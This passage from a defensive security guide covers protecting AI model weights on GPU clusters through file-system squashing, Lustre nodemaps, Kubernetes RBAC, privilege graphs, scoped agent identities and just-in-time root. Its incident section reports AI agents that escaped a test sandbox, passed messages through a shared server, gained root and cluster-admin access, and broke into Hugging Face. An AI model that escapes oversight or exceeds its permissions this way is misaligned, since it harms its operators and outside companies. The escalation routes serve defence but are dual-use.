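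Root squashing, which is also on by default, replaces user ID 0 with an anonymous ID, normally 65534. It prevents an intruder from opening everyone's files directly as root and from creating files that belong to root. But it changes only ID 0, so the intruder can still switch to user 20017 first. Root squashing is worth keeping on, but it doesn't protect checkpoints, because they belong to an ordinary user.

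A related option, all_squash, is more useful for weights. It replaces every client's user ID with one the administrator chooses. If the server lets only the training nodes mount run 17's folder and maps all their users to ID 20017, root on a training node can't pose as another run's user in that folder. The administrator can use the same option to share a released model read-only with the serving nodes. However, the server normally identifies nodes by network address, which an intruder may be able to fake.

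Squashing root can also break jobs. In a mailing-list exchange with Sebastien (2025), an administrator reported that right after the site restricted root on a Lustre file system, all Slurm jobs failed for users whose directories weren't readable by everyone. Sebastien replied that the servers might be misconfigured. Making the directories readable by everyone would have cleared the error message, but it would also have exposed the files to every user. File systems often let administrators exempt particular clients from squashing. According to AWS's *Lustre root squash*, root on an exempt client has unrestricted access, so the exemption list should contain only administrative machines.

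### Kerberos and client certificates

Kerberos requires proof of identity instead of trusting the user ID a client claims. A user or program authenticates to a central server and receives a ticket, which the client uses to prove to the file server whose requests it is sending. Root on a development node can no longer pose as user 20017 unless that user has a ticket or a stored key on the node. ArchWiki notes that root's operations authenticate as the machine's own account. Administrators can override this for software that must create files as root, but Red Hat's *Creating files as root on krb5-secured NFS* warns that doing so effectively turns an unauthenticated root user on the client into the server's superuser.

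NFS offers three levels of Kerberos protection. The basic level only authenticates users, the next also detects changes to the data, and the highest encrypts it. Checkpoints need the highest level if an intruder could read the storage network's traffic.

However, Kerberos is awkward for long training runs because its tickets expire within hours, as Macklem and Lever (2026) note in *Remote Procedure Call Identity Squashing via x.509 Certificate Fields*. A job that lasts for months needs either a service that keeps renewing its ticket or a permanent key on its nodes, and anyone with root on one of those nodes could steal the ticket or the key. According to Myklebust and Lever's *Towards Remote Procedure Call Encryption by Default*, AUTH_SYS also remains common because administrators using Kerberos have to give every client its own key, and because hardware that speeds up Kerberos encryption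 never reached the market.

A 2022 internet standard protects NFS connections with TLS, the encryption that websites use. If both sides present certificates, the server can verify which machine it is talking to, and an intruder can't get in by faking an address. But TLS identifies only the machine, so someone with root on a genuine node can still pose as another user. The standard also doesn't cover RDMA, which many clusters use to make storage faster.

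Macklem and Lever propose closing the gap by putting the user ID in the machine's certificate. The server would ignore the AUTH_SYS user ID in each request and use the one in the certificate. Every training node would have a certificate for user 20017, so root on a node could act only as that user on the server. This has the same effect as the all_squash setup described above, but relies on a certificate instead of a network address. It would suit training and serving nodes that run one job at a time. The proposal was still a draft in September 2026, so most clusters can't use it yet.

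### Lustre's nodemap

Lustre, a parallel file system common on large research clusters, spreads files over many servers. Its nodemap feature sorts clients into groups and sets rules for each group. *Lustre Nodemap Update* (Buisson, 2024) describes the main rules. The "admin" setting lets root on a client remain root on the file system. The "trusted" setting accepts the clients' user IDs without translating them. Other settings replace unknown user IDs with an anonymous one or deny them access. An administrator can also restrict a group to one directory.

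Translating user IDs works well against the intruder on the development node. An example in *Practical Multi-Tenancy for HPC/Cloud in 2026* (The Lustre Collective, 2026) gives each group its own range of 100,000 IDs. Suppose Lustre adds 100,000 to the IDs from training nodes and 200,000 to those from development nodes. Run 17's checkpoints then belong to user 120017. An intruder who poses as user 20017 on a development node becomes user 220017, who doesn't own them. If the development group can mount only its own directory, the intruder can't even see the checkpoints.

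This works only if Lustre puts each client in the right group. It normally does so by network address, and root on a client may be able to change that address. *Changing nodemap membership paradigms* (Buisson, 2025) describes two ways to make the addresses trustworthy, either giving users no root access on the clients or requiring each client to also prove its identity through Kerberos or a shared secret key. The Lustre Collective also relies on separate networks for different groups. To protect weights, a company should use both keys and separate networks, because the purpose is to limit the damage after someone gets root.

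Buisson also describes a newer method, still in development in 2025, in which Lustre identifies a client by its key alone. Administrators wouldn't have to update lists of addresses when nodes move between groups, and containers on the same node could belong to different groups. But a stolen key would work from any machine that can reach the servers and isn't on a list of banned addresses. Under the older method, the thief also needs an address from the right group. For a training cluster whose nodes rarely move, the older method seems safer.

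Nodemap doesn't separate users within a group. If all training runs share one group, root on any training node can still pose as the user of any other run, so runs with valuable weights need their own groups. Containers create a similar problem when the node mounts the whole file system and gives each container only one directory. The Lustre Collective notes that the separation then depends entirely on Kubernetes and container security, and an intruder who escapes from a container can reach everything the node has mounted.

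### Copies outside the store

Permissions on the store don't protect copies that jobs make elsewhere. In the example, each serving node keeps a full copy of the weights in GPU memory. If a node's eight GPUs have 192 GB each, or about 1.5 TB in total, the weights leave about half a terabyte for processing requests.

A training node holds much less at any one time. In fully sharded training, the software divides each layer's weights among all the GPUs, so each of the 1,000 nodes holds about 1 GB of the model's weights, plus its share of the optimizer's data. But a GPU needs all of a layer's weights to compute with it, so the GPUs collect the missing parts from each other before each layer and discard them afterwards. If the model has 100 layers of 10 GB each, all 100 pass through every node at least once in each training step.

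An intruder with root on a single training node can therefore save each layer as it arrives and get the whole terabyte without accessing the weight store. If the node can't save data that quickly, the intruder can take a few layers at each step, because the weights usually change very little from one step to the next. Many large runs divide the model so that each node handles only some of the layers. If a node handles ten of the 100 layers, it receives only 100 GB, and the intruder needs access to more nodes to get the rest. Engineers choose these layouts for speed, so a company shouldn't count on them for security.

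Other copies are easier to avoid:

- **Local caches.** Serving software often saves the model on the node's own disk so that it can restart faster. The copy remains after the job ends and survives a reboot, so an intruder who boots the node from another image can read it from an unencrypted disk. The job can load the model directly from the store instead.
- **Crash dumps.** When a program crashes, Linux may write its memory to a file, and monitoring software may upload that file to another system. Administrators should turn this off for jobs that handle weights.
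- **Backups.** RAND recommends regular backups of model weights and says that they help prevent theft. They help a company recover from loss or tampering, but a backup is another copy for a thief to target. It needs the same encryption as the original and a different administrator, so that one person can't delete both.
- **Evaluation copies.** Researchers often download a checkpoint to a development node to test it, sometimes alongside test code from outside the company. Most tests only send text to the model and score its answers, so the company can run the checkpoint on a protected node and let the test code send requests to it. Research on the model's internal workings needs closer access and should run on protected nodes too.
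- **Compressed versions.** Companies often reduce the precision of the weights to make a model cheaper to run. At half a byte per parameter, the example model takes up only 250 GB. It may be nearly as useful to a thief as the original, and it takes a quarter of the time to copy.

The table counts the full copies in the example after a 12-week run, assuming 50 serving nodes, five evaluation nodes and hourly checkpoints.

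| Location | Full copies without limits | Full copies with limits | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints in the store | 2,016 | 15 | Keep the last three and one for each week |
| Released model in the store | 1 | 1 | None |
| Backups | 2 | 2 | None |
| Training nodes' GPU memory | 1, spread over 1,000 nodes | 1, spread over 1,000 nodes | None |
| Serving nodes' GPU memory | 50 | 50 | None |
| Serving nodes' disks | 50 | 0 | Load from the store |
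| Evaluation nodes' memory and disks | 10 | 2 | Two protected nodes without caches |
| **Total** | **2,130** | **71** | |

The drop from 2,130 copies to 71 overstates the security benefit. The 2,016 checkpoints share the same permissions, so a thief who can read one can probably read the rest, and deleting most of them removes few routes of attack. Deleting them does save about 14 petabytes of storage and makes it practical to keep the central inventory of models that RAND recommends. Moving evaluations off the development nodes removes only eight copies but probably improves security more, because those nodes have looser rules, more users and more untested code.

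Keeping fewer copies can make restarts slower, however. If all 50 serving nodes restart at once without local caches, the store has to deliver 50 TB, which takes over four minutes at 200 GB per second. A company that can't accept that delay can keep the caches, but it should encrypt them with a key that each node holds only in memory, so that they become unreadable when the node reboots. The node then has to download the model again after a reboot, but not when only the serving job restarts.

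## How automation accounts lead indirectly to root

The weight store checks which account a request comes from, but not who controls that account. Many accounts on an AI cluster belong to software that starts jobs, installs drivers or builds images. These accounts often don't have root on any machine, but whoever controls one can still use it to get root, because an account that can start or change a more powerful program can usually make that program act on its behalf.

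### Kubernetes permissions that allow more than their names suggest

Kubernetes uses role-based access control (RBAC). A role lists actions, such as "get" or "create", and the kinds of object they apply to. A binding gives the role to a person or service account, either in one namespace or across the cluster. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* lists permissions that a holder can use to gain more.

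On a training cluster, the most important of these is permission to create pods. A new pod can run under any service account in its namespace and mount the secrets and volumes there, so anyone who can create pods effectively has all of that access. In the example, a researcher whose own account can't open the store could still read run 17's checkpoints this way. The Restricted standard keeps the researcher from getting root on the node through a privileged pod, but it doesn't limit which service account the pod uses. The Kubernetes documentation advises administrators to consider boundaries within a namespace weak, so each run with valuable weights should have its own namespace.

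Kubernetes keeps passwords, tokens and keys in objects called Secrets. Anyone who reads a Secret can use the credential inside it. A program that can list Secrets can read them, because the list includes their contents. An administrator who assumes the list contains only names might let a program list Secrets but not get them.

The nodes/proxy permission gives access to the kubelet, the agent that can run commands in every pod on its node. Monitoring software often uses this permission to collect measurements, though the narrower nodes/metrics permission is often enough. Even the "get" version of nodes/proxy isn't read-only, and requests made this way bypass the API server's admission checks and audit log. On a training node, they could expose the weights in the job's memory.

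Permission to edit admission rules is just as powerful. The API server can call an outside program, known as an admission webhook, before it stores an object. Someone who controls the webhook's configuration can read every object that users submit. Some webhooks also let them change those objects, for example by adding a container to an administrator's pod. Permission to edit a namespace's labels can also be enough, because one edit changes the training namespace from Restricted to Privileged.

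Other permissions let an account issue tokens for existing service accounts, impersonate other users, or grant roles with more power than its own. Google Cloud's *Best practices for GKE RBAC* tells administrators to look for several of these when they design roles. They should also keep automation out of the system:masters group, whose members skip all role checks and keep that power even if their role bindings are removed.

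### Roles that come with third-party software

Many of these roles come with operators, such as NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which are programs that companies install to manage other software on the cluster. The vendor supplies the roles, and because it wants its product to install without errors on every customer's cluster, it has little reason to ask for fewer permissions. *Take Over the Whole Cluster* (Yang et al., 2023) found that third-party Kubernetes applications had excessive permissions, which an attacker who controlled one node could use to take over the cluster.

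Removing unused permissions gives only limited protection. *KubeFence* (2025) recorded what five Kubernetes operators did during normal work and generated a minimal role for each. It then tested malicious configurations with those roles in force, and the roles blocked none of them. A role can allow an operator to create pods but can't restrict their settings, so an operator that needs to create ordinary pods can also create one on the host's network. The paper's own filter, which checks the settings in each request, blocked every attack.

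The experiment tested roles without the Restricted standard, which would have rejected a pod on the host's network. But some operators, including NVIDIA's, need exemptions from that standard, and a company should write those exemptions as narrowly as it writes the roles.

*Breaking the Bulkhead* (2025) examines operators that follow references from one namespace into another, which can undo the separation between users even when their own roles are correct. *KubeCap* (2026) warns that excessive Linux capabilities in a container can affect the whole Kubernetes cluster as well as the container's node.

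### Build pipelines and image registries

The build pipeline uploads container images to a registry, the server from which nodes download them. Each image runs with the permissions of the job that uses it, so someone who controls the pipeline can add code to the serving job's image and wait for the next release to deploy it.

Pipelines also run code that nobody has reviewed. Building and testing a program usually involves running scripts from its repository, and many pipelines do this as soon as someone proposes a change. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In a technical report published that August, OpenAI describes how the agents got one of Hugging Face's pipelines to run code from a draft change that nobody had merged. If a pipeline's upload credential is available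 while such code runs, whoever proposed the change can steal it.

A company can prevent an automation account from putting unreviewed code into production by splitting the pipeline between several accounts. One account builds and tests unreviewed code and can upload images only to a test area. A separate service holds the signing key, which the build can't access, and signs images for production after checking that they come from reviewed code. The deployment account can choose among signed images but can't create them.

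The registry needs protection too, because anyone with the right permission can point a tag, the readable label for an image, to a different image. During the same incident, agents placed their own image in OpenAI's registry cache under the name of a trusted image. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran it.

The job specification given earlier avoids this problem because it identifies the image by its digest, a fingerprint computed from the contents. A node rejects any image whose contents don't match the digest.

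### Finding indirect routes with a graph

It's hard to find these routes by reading roles one at a time, because each role may look reasonable. A graph makes them easier to find:

1. Draw a point for each identity and each asset that needs protection.
2. Draw an arrow from one point to another if whoever controls the first can act as the second or change it. For stored weights, let an arrow mean "can read".
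3. Start from one identity and mark every point its arrows lead to. Then follow the arrows from those points, and continue until no new points turn up.

The marked points are everything someone might reach by taking over the starting identity. A person can do this by hand for seven identities, and a computer can do it for many thousands. Open-source tools such as KubeHound draw many of the arrows automatically from a cluster's configuration.

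Suppose the example cluster has some common weaknesses. Researchers can edit the build pipeline's instructions because they are in the same repository as the training code. The pipeline builds the images for every job and for the nodes. Each training node runs a pod with the GPU management software's service account, which can start privileged pods on any node. The node agent in this graph runs on a training node, while the promoter and the serving job run elsewhere. Checkpoints use a format that can't contain code, so the training job can't take over the promoter through them.

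| Identity | Arrows lead to | Reaches at first | Reaches once researchers can't change the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Training job, build pipeline | All six other identities, checkpoints, released model | Training job, checkpoints |
| Training job | Checkpoints | Checkpoints | No change |
| Checkpoint promoter | Checkpoints, released model | Checkpoints, released model | No change |
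| Serving job | Released model | Released model | No change |
| Node agent | Training job, GPU management software | Four other identities, checkpoints, released model | No change |
| GPU management software | Node agent, promoter, serving job | Four other identities, checkpoints, released model | No change |
| Build pipeline | Training job, promoter, serving job, node agent | Five other identities, checkpoints, released model | No change |

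The researcher's arrows lead to the training job and the build pipeline. Arrows from those two lead to the checkpoints, the promoter, the serving job and the node agent. A third step adds the released model and the GPU management software, and further steps add nothing new. The researcher has no direct permission to read any weights, but can reach all of them and get root on every node.

To prevent the researcher from controlling the build pipeline, the company moves the pipeline's instructions to a repository where every change needs another person's approval. A separate account, which can publish only training images, builds the researchers' code. With these changes, the researcher can reach only the training job and its checkpoints.

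The change works this well only because the researcher had no other route to the weights. If researchers could also edit the GPU Operator's configuration, they would still reach both sets of weights, and moving the pipeline would have achieved very little. The company should therefore recompute the graph for each proposed change, preferably before making it.

The node agent can still reach the serving job and the released model, because a pod with the GPU management software's service account runs on its node and the agent can use that account. The company can keep the powerful account on separate nodes and give the pods on training nodes an account that can't create anything. That removes the arrow from the node agent to the GPU management software, so the node agent reaches only the training job and its checkpoints. The Kubernetes documentation similarly recommends limiting the number of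 nodes that run pods with powerful accounts and keeping untrusted pods off those nodes.

The build pipeline and the GPU management software remain powerful after both changes, so a company should guard their accounts as carefully as its administrators' accounts.

### What the graph leaves out

A graph drawn from a cluster's configuration doesn't include unknown vulnerabilities. The example has no arrow from the training job to the node agent because an ordinary user shouldn't be able to get root on the node. A flaw in the kernel or the GPU driver would open that path without any change to the configuration.

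The company can still add the arrow itself to see what such a flaw would expose. If the node agent can use the GPU management software's account, the training job then reaches the promoter, the serving job and the released model. If the company has removed that route, the training job reaches the node agent but no weights beyond the checkpoints it could already read. Adding arrows like this is probably the most useful thing a company can do with the graph, since it shows which repairs would limit the damage from a flaw that nobody has found yet.

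The graph also omits credentials that its builders don't know about, such as a key in a log or an old disk image. It can also include routes that don't work, because an admission rule may block something that a role allows. And it goes out of date quickly. OpenAI notes that several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks can create gaps, so an annual review isn't enough.

### Account design in the July 2026 incident

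The agents in OpenAI's tests advanced by combining software flaws, exposed credentials and existing permissions. OpenAI warns that such combinations "may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately", which is a good reason to use a graph.

By design, many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential for Artifactory, an internal server that supplied them with software packages. An earlier OpenAI post on research infrastructure had described a stricter aim, to limit secrets to authorized workloads and give people least-privilege access for a limited time. Agents working on unrelated tasks used the shared credential to leave each other messages on the server, which didn't require exploiting a flaw. In late June, other agents exploited a previously unknown flaw to turn it into an administrator credential.

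Separate credentials wouldn't necessarily have prevented that, because the flaw might have worked from any valid account. But they would have made it easier to identify the workload responsible and cut it off without affecting the others. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on July 5 and 6 and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. On July 8, agents got internet access through another previously unknown flaw in the same server, which many workloads could still reach after the credential fix.

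On July 19, agents got root on a worker node at OpenAI and could move from there into connected systems. That day, agents also became administrators of a Kubernetes cluster and got tokens for the company's secrets manager, its cloud access system and the pipeline platform for that environment. OpenAI's account doesn't make clear whether the cluster takeover began with the worker node or with a separate break-in to Artifactory the same day. On July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

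At Hugging Face, one stolen credential was properly limited. It belonged to a production node, and an agent that obtained it could read information about that node and its pod. Kubernetes refused the agent's attempts to list other objects in the cluster or read the cluster's Secrets. Least privilege should limit what an intruder can do with a stolen credential in this way.

Other accounts at Hugging Face had much wider permissions. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* describes a role that could create pods across the cluster and an unrestricted credential shared by several clusters. According to OpenAI, agents went from running code in a single pod to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms that the intruder collected credentials after gaining access to a node. *Every credential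 was a read*, by the security company Delinea, classifies ten of the escalation's twelve steps as reads. A company that guards only write permissions would have missed most of these steps.

*Privilege escalation in AWS Elastic Kubernetes Service* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2023) had described part of the route, from a pod to control of a cluster, three years earlier. A graph could have shown this path in advance, unlike the unknown flaws in Artifactory. In its technical timeline, Hugging Face lists "overly broad access, and long-lived credentials" among the weaknesses, and notes that a capable human attacker could have exploited them too.

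OpenAI's repairs cover both the accounts and the systems around them:

- It removed Artifactory from the affected research environment, after first removing the shared credential.
- It closed the route to cluster administrator and began rebuilding the compromised cluster.
- It now requires virtual-machine sandboxes for high-risk or untrusted code written by models.
- It is adding network controls that a compromised workload or service can't change, and monitoring for changes to permissions and the control plane.

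OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company has reduced standing privileges, the permissions that accounts hold all the time. The paper doesn't specify which accounts lost privileges or how many privileges remain, so outsiders can't judge how much this changed. Hugging Face replaced the affected credentials and introduced stricter admission controls.

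### Identities for AI agents

AI agents that do research need accounts too. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (Soni, 2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Letting an agent use the account of the researcher who started it is the easiest way to give it access, but also the worst, because the agent gets every permission the researcher has accumulated and the logs don't show whether the agent or the researcher took a given action.

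Each agent should instead have its own identity, linked in the logs to the researcher who assigned the task. Its permissions should include only what the task needs, and nothing that the researcher isn't allowed to do. Suppose a researcher can submit jobs to five training runs and asks an agent to find out why run 17 keeps crashing. The agent needs to read that run's logs and perhaps propose a change to its code. If run 17 has its own namespace, this Kubernetes role is enough for the logs:

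```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  name: read-logs
  namespace: run-17
rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods", "pods/log"]
  verbs: ["get", "list"]
```

In the graph, an agent with this role has no arrow to the training job. An agent that uses the researcher's account has all the researcher's arrows, including the one to the training job and its checkpoints. But the role is safe only if the run doesn't print credentials in its logs or put them in its pods' settings.

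Agents that need to run experiments should submit requests to a small service that starts jobs from a fixed template, rather than create pods themselves. The agent can choose the code and the number of GPUs, up to a limit, but the service sets the namespace, user ID and service account. These experiments should run in a namespace without access to the weight store unless the task requires a particular model.

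An agent's credentials should expire when its task ends. If 30,000 agents each worked on one-hour tasks around the clock, 720,000 tasks a day would need credentials, so the scheduler has to issue them automatically. It doesn't need to create a role for each task. Agents doing the same kind of work in the same namespace can share a service account, because each pod's token also identifies the pod. For tasks that last weeks, the scheduler can keep renewing a short-lived credential as long as the task remains approved, but the agent shouldn't be able to extend its own access.

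The same limits have to apply when an agent starts other agents. It should be able to pass on only permissions it already has, and they should expire no later than its own. Agents on unrelated tasks also shouldn't be able to write to a service that the others read, which was how agents came to exchange messages through the package server.

Human approval doesn't work as the main control at this scale. Anthropic screens every action before its agents carry it out. In August, this screening made more than a billion decisions and blocked about one action in 47,000, or over 21,000 in total. A second system reviews activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, but only about 50 of these reach a person, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026). Screening helps only if the monitor recognizes a harmful action, whereas an account without permission to read the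 weight store can't read it even if the monitor makes a mistake.

People can still approve the few changes that would give an agent more power, such as changes to roles, admission rules and build pipeline instructions. An agent may propose such a change, but no agent should be able to approve it.

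## Administering machines without permanent root access

An engineer with root access to every node can reach everything on them, as can a powerful automation account. Yet most work that needs root takes minutes and concerns a single node. *Zero Trust, Least Privilege, and Just-in-Time Access* (2025) argues that least privilege depends on eliminating standing privileges, which build up when a company struggles to adjust employees' access as their circumstances change. Without standing root, engineers request a specific privilege when a repair requires it and lose it afterwards.

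### A GPU that drops off its bus

A GPU connects to the rest of its server through PCI Express, a high-speed bus. If NVIDIA's driver can't reach a GPU over this bus, it writes error code Xid 79 to the kernel log, with a message that the GPU "has fallen off the bus". According to NVIDIA's *Xid Errors*, the cause is often a hardware fault on the connection, but it can also be a failing GPU or a driver problem.

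Suppose this happens at night on node 412 of the example training cluster. The job crashes and restarts from its last checkpoint on a spare node. The repair of node 412 could then go like this:

| Time | Stage | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 02:14 | Alert | Monitoring software finds Xid 79 in the node's log |
| 02:15 | Isolation | The software closes the node to new jobs and removes any that remain |
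| 02:20 | Request | The on-call engineer asks to power cycle node 412 and gives the incident number |
| 02:23 | Approval | A second engineer approves that command for that node |
| 02:24 | Limited action | A broker, a program that runs approved commands, saves the driver's logs and power cycles the node |
| 02:40 | Log | The broker records both engineers' names, the command and the result |
| 02:53 | Expiry | The approval lapses, so nobody can use it to power cycle the node again |

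The engineer never logs in to the node. NVSentinel, NVIDIA's fault-handling software for Kubernetes, can automate most of the sequence. NVIDIA's *NVSentinel Overview* reports its use on clusters of up to about 1,100 nodes. In *GPU Fault Detection with NVSentinel on Azure AKS*, an engineer injected a fault on a cluster with H100 GPUs, and NVSentinel closed the node to new jobs about 20 seconds later. By default, NVSentinel only monitors. If administrators turn on its other functions, a circuit breaker prevents it from closing too many nodes at once.

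NVSentinel requests a repair by creating a Kubernetes object that names the node and the action, such as a reboot or a GPU reset. Its Janitor component reads these requests and passes them to a separate program, the Janitor Provider, which holds the cloud credentials and carries out the repair (NVIDIA, *Janitor*). In manual mode, Janitor waits for a person to approve and perform the action. Janitor deletes completed requests after 14 days by default, so the company should copy them to a log store that the cluster's administrators can't change.

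The broker needs commands for a forced reboot and a full power cycle as well as an ordinary reboot, because milder repairs don't always work. In a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *[Multi-GPU] 4x RTX 3090 "GPU has fallen off the bus*, a user reports that two attempts to reset the GPU failed and that an ordinary shutdown then hung. The user recovered the machine by making the kernel reboot immediately. Dell's *PowerEdge:XE9680* says that GPUs missing from this eight-GPU server may reappear after an AC power cycle, which cuts power to the whole machine.

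If the GPU is still missing, the company has to involve the hardware vendor. In *GPU Node Triage*, NVIDIA asks for the output of nvidia-bug-report.sh, a diagnostic script that it says to run as root. The script is the same for every fault, so the broker can run it and give the engineer the result.

### Time-limited grants

Some repairs require a root shell, because the engineer can't tell in advance which commands will help. The company can then grant root to one engineer, on one node, for two hours. With SSH, the standard tool for remote logins, a company service can sign a certificate that names the engineer and expires at a set time.

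In *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of Google's *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues suggest granting temporary access where a company has no finer controls. The access can follow a schedule, such as an on-call shift, or start on request. They add that the company can use records of these grants to see which tasks come up often and reduce the need for temporary access.

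Replacing permanent root access with temporary grants looks like a very large reduction when measured in person-hours. If 40 engineers hold root permanently, they have 40 × 8,760 = 350,400 person-hours of access a year. If the company instead issues 200 two-hour grants a year, the total is 400 person-hours, or about 0.1 percent of the original.

This overstates the gain in security, because attackers choose when to strike. With 200 grants spread evenly over 40 engineers, each engineer gets one about every 73 days. An attacker who controls an engineer's laptop can wait for the next grant, and two hours is long enough to copy the 1 TB model nine times over a 10-gigabit link. The attacker can also request one in the engineer's name or take over the system that approves grants. The person-hours calculation leaves out that system's account, which is the most powerful one because it can grant root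 access to any node at any hour.

Limiting each grant of root access to one node may help more than making the grant short. Permanent root covered all 1,000 training nodes, whereas an attacker who waits for a grant on node 412 gets only that node. If the company has already cleared the node of jobs, no job there is using the weights.

An SSH server normally checks the certificate only at login, so a session can stay open after the certificate expires unless the company closes it. During the two hours, someone with root can also create a new account or hide a program that restores their access later. The company should therefore reinstall the node from its image after every root session.

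### Approval by a second person

A malicious engineer can request temporary root access as easily as an honest one, which is the main reason to require a second person's approval. The approval should cover only the exact command, node and period in the request, and the system must prevent people from approving their own requests.

The approver has to understand what the engineer intends to do. A request to "power cycle node 412" is easy to judge, but a request for "root on node 412 for two hours" could cover almost any action. Barrett and colleagues recommend asking people to approve small, specific operations where possible.

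An engineer asked to approve a request may not feel able to refuse a manager, or a colleague standing at their desk. To reduce this social pressure, the company can let approvers refer a request to the security team afterwards, or have someone independent audit a share of the approvals. The 200 grants in the example come to about four a week, few enough for people to read properly. With hundreds a day, people would probably start approving them without looking.

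Two-person approval has a technical weakness because the requester and approver usually have the same kind of company-managed laptop. An attacker who can break into one can probably break into the other and approve their own request. For very risky operations, Barrett and colleagues suggest that the requester also confirm the operation on a hardened phone. This makes a compromised laptop harder to misuse, but a malicious engineer would just confirm their own request, so the company still needs the second person. Neither measure stops two engineers who are working together.

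### Brokers that run only listed commands

Google describes a broker called Tool Proxy in the same book. It works as follows:

1. The engineer sends the proxy a command, for example to stop a job.
2. The proxy logs the request and checks whether the engineer's group may run that command.
3. If the command is sensitive, the proxy waits for approval from a member of another group.
4. The proxy runs the command and returns the output to the engineer.

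The servers refuse direct connections except in emergencies. Running commands through a broker also produces better records than a root shell does. Barrett and colleagues note that a knowledgeable insider can easily get around many tools that record interactive sessions, whereas a broker keeps its log on a different machine from the one the command affects.

Tool Proxy is part of a Google project called Zero Touch Prod, which requires every change to the company's live systems to come from automation, pass a software check or go through an audited emergency procedure. Google estimates that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or mitigated about 13 percent of the outages it evaluated. The book doesn't explain how Google calculated this figure, which covers outages and so doesn't measure how much a broker reduces theft. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) includes a typo in a cluster's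 name and a command typed into the wrong window among the accidents to prevent. The estimate is a good argument for using a broker even at a company that trusts all its engineers.

A broker offers little protection if its list of allowed actions is too broad. Google's sample policy allows members of one group to run its cluster management tool with any options, as long as someone else approves. An equivalent rule for kubectl, the Kubernetes command-line tool, could let an engineer get root by starting a privileged pod. The list should contain narrow actions, such as "reboot this node". A smaller company can get some of the same benefit from SSH itself, which can restrict a key to running a single script.

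The broker also becomes a target. Google says its proxies don't add high privileges of their own, because they pass on the identity of the person making the request. Other brokers hold powerful credentials. According to NVIDIA's *Janitor Provider Configuration*, the Janitor Provider needs permission to reboot and terminate machines on AWS. An attacker who took it over could shut down the cluster, but couldn't use those two permissions to read a node's memory.

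On a cluster without a cloud provider's interface, the Janitor Provider reboots a node by starting a privileged container on it. An account that can start such containers on any node can get root on any node, so one program now has the root access that 40 engineers used to have. The program is easier to guard and monitor than 40 people, but the company has to protect it as part of the control plane.

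### Node images without a login shell

A company can also remove the shell from the nodes. Talos, a Linux system for Kubernetes, has no shell or interactive console, according to *Talos Linux* (2025) by its maker, Sidero Labs. Administrators manage it through an API, and both sides of each connection prove their identity with certificates. The certificates also carry roles. A reader can perform operations that Sidero Labs considers safe, an operator can also reboot or shut down a node, and an admin can do everything.

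The system files on a Talos node are read-only, so administrators must replace the node's image to change any of them, including the GPU driver. This leaves an intruder fewer places to put a program that survives a reboot. But even a small fix to these files disrupts the training run as much as a driver upgrade does.

Administrators can still open a shell on some systems that ship without one. Sidero Labs' *From image integrity to zero-trust clusters* (2026) introduces a debug command that starts a privileged container on a Talos node, using any image the administrator chooses. The container shares the host's network and process list. The examples in Cozystack's *talm debug*, the documentation for a related tool, use this command to open a shell. Bottlerocket, AWS's operating system for containers, also has an admin container, off by default, that can provide a root shell.

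Such a command is useful in an emergency, but anyone allowed to run it effectively has root. The company should make the Talos admin role a temporary grant and give on-call engineers the operator role. It can also restrict which images a node accepts, but Sidero Labs' *What's new in Talos* notes that a node still pulls an image without verification if no configured rule matches it. The last rule should therefore cover every image the others miss.

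Kubernetes permissions can also undo the protection, because anyone allowed to start privileged pods can open a shell inside one. Omni, the platform Sidero Labs sells for managing Talos clusters, by default gives everyone with its operator or admin role administrator access to Kubernetes on every cluster, according to the company's *Security model*. Removing the shell therefore achieves little unless the company running the clusters also changes this default.

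### Emergency access

The certificate service, the approval system and the broker all depend on the company's identity service, where staff log in, to verify who is making a request. If the identity service fails, nobody can get a grant, including the engineers who have to repair it. *Building emergency pathways in your software (never to be used)* describes a login service and a database that depend on each other, so neither can start if both go down.

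Companies therefore keep emergency credentials that work without the identity service, which is called break-glass access. For example, a company could put a hardware security key in a sealed, tamper-evident bag in a safe, and give its PIN to someone who can't open the safe. The identity servers would accept the key directly. The company could keep a second set at another site in case of a fire or a lost key.

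These emergency credentials have to stay valid for longer than any outage the company expects, so two hours is too short. Google warns that short-lived credentials become a "time bomb" if an outage outlasts them. The safe and the separate PIN offset some of the risk added by the longer lifetime. The company should also replace the keys well before they expire, in case an outage starts on their last day.

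The emergency key for an identity service outage should open only the identity servers and the few machines they depend on. Engineers' first task is to restore that service, and then they can use ordinary grants again. A separate key can open the control plane, but someone with root there can start jobs anywhere, so the company should guard that key as carefully as the weights. Running jobs can usually continue during the outage because they use tokens from the cluster rather than staff logins.

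Both opening the safe and using the key should trigger an alert. Someone with root can stop a server from logging, so the alert has to leave the machine as the login begins. The alert also has to reach people whose usual chat system may be down, perhaps because that system uses the same identity service. Barrett and colleagues advise limiting emergency access to the team responsible for keeping the service running. For emergencies that affect Google's network access controls, they recommend accepting connections only from a few rooms with extra physical security.

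Afterwards, someone has to check whether each use of emergency access was justified. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a team that reviews the past week's uses at a regular meeting, where colleagues know the work well enough to notice unneeded access. A central security team looks for attacks that spread between teams, which a single team could miss. If engineers keep using emergency access for the same task, the broker probably needs a new command. The company should also replace any key that someone has used and reinstall the affected machines.

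Staff also need to practice. Google points out that rarely used tools confuse people under stress, and recommends setting a minimum interval between exercises. A drill should include fetching the key from the safe and logging in while the identity service is unavailable, because people can easily miss a dependency when writing a plan.

### Debugging a driver

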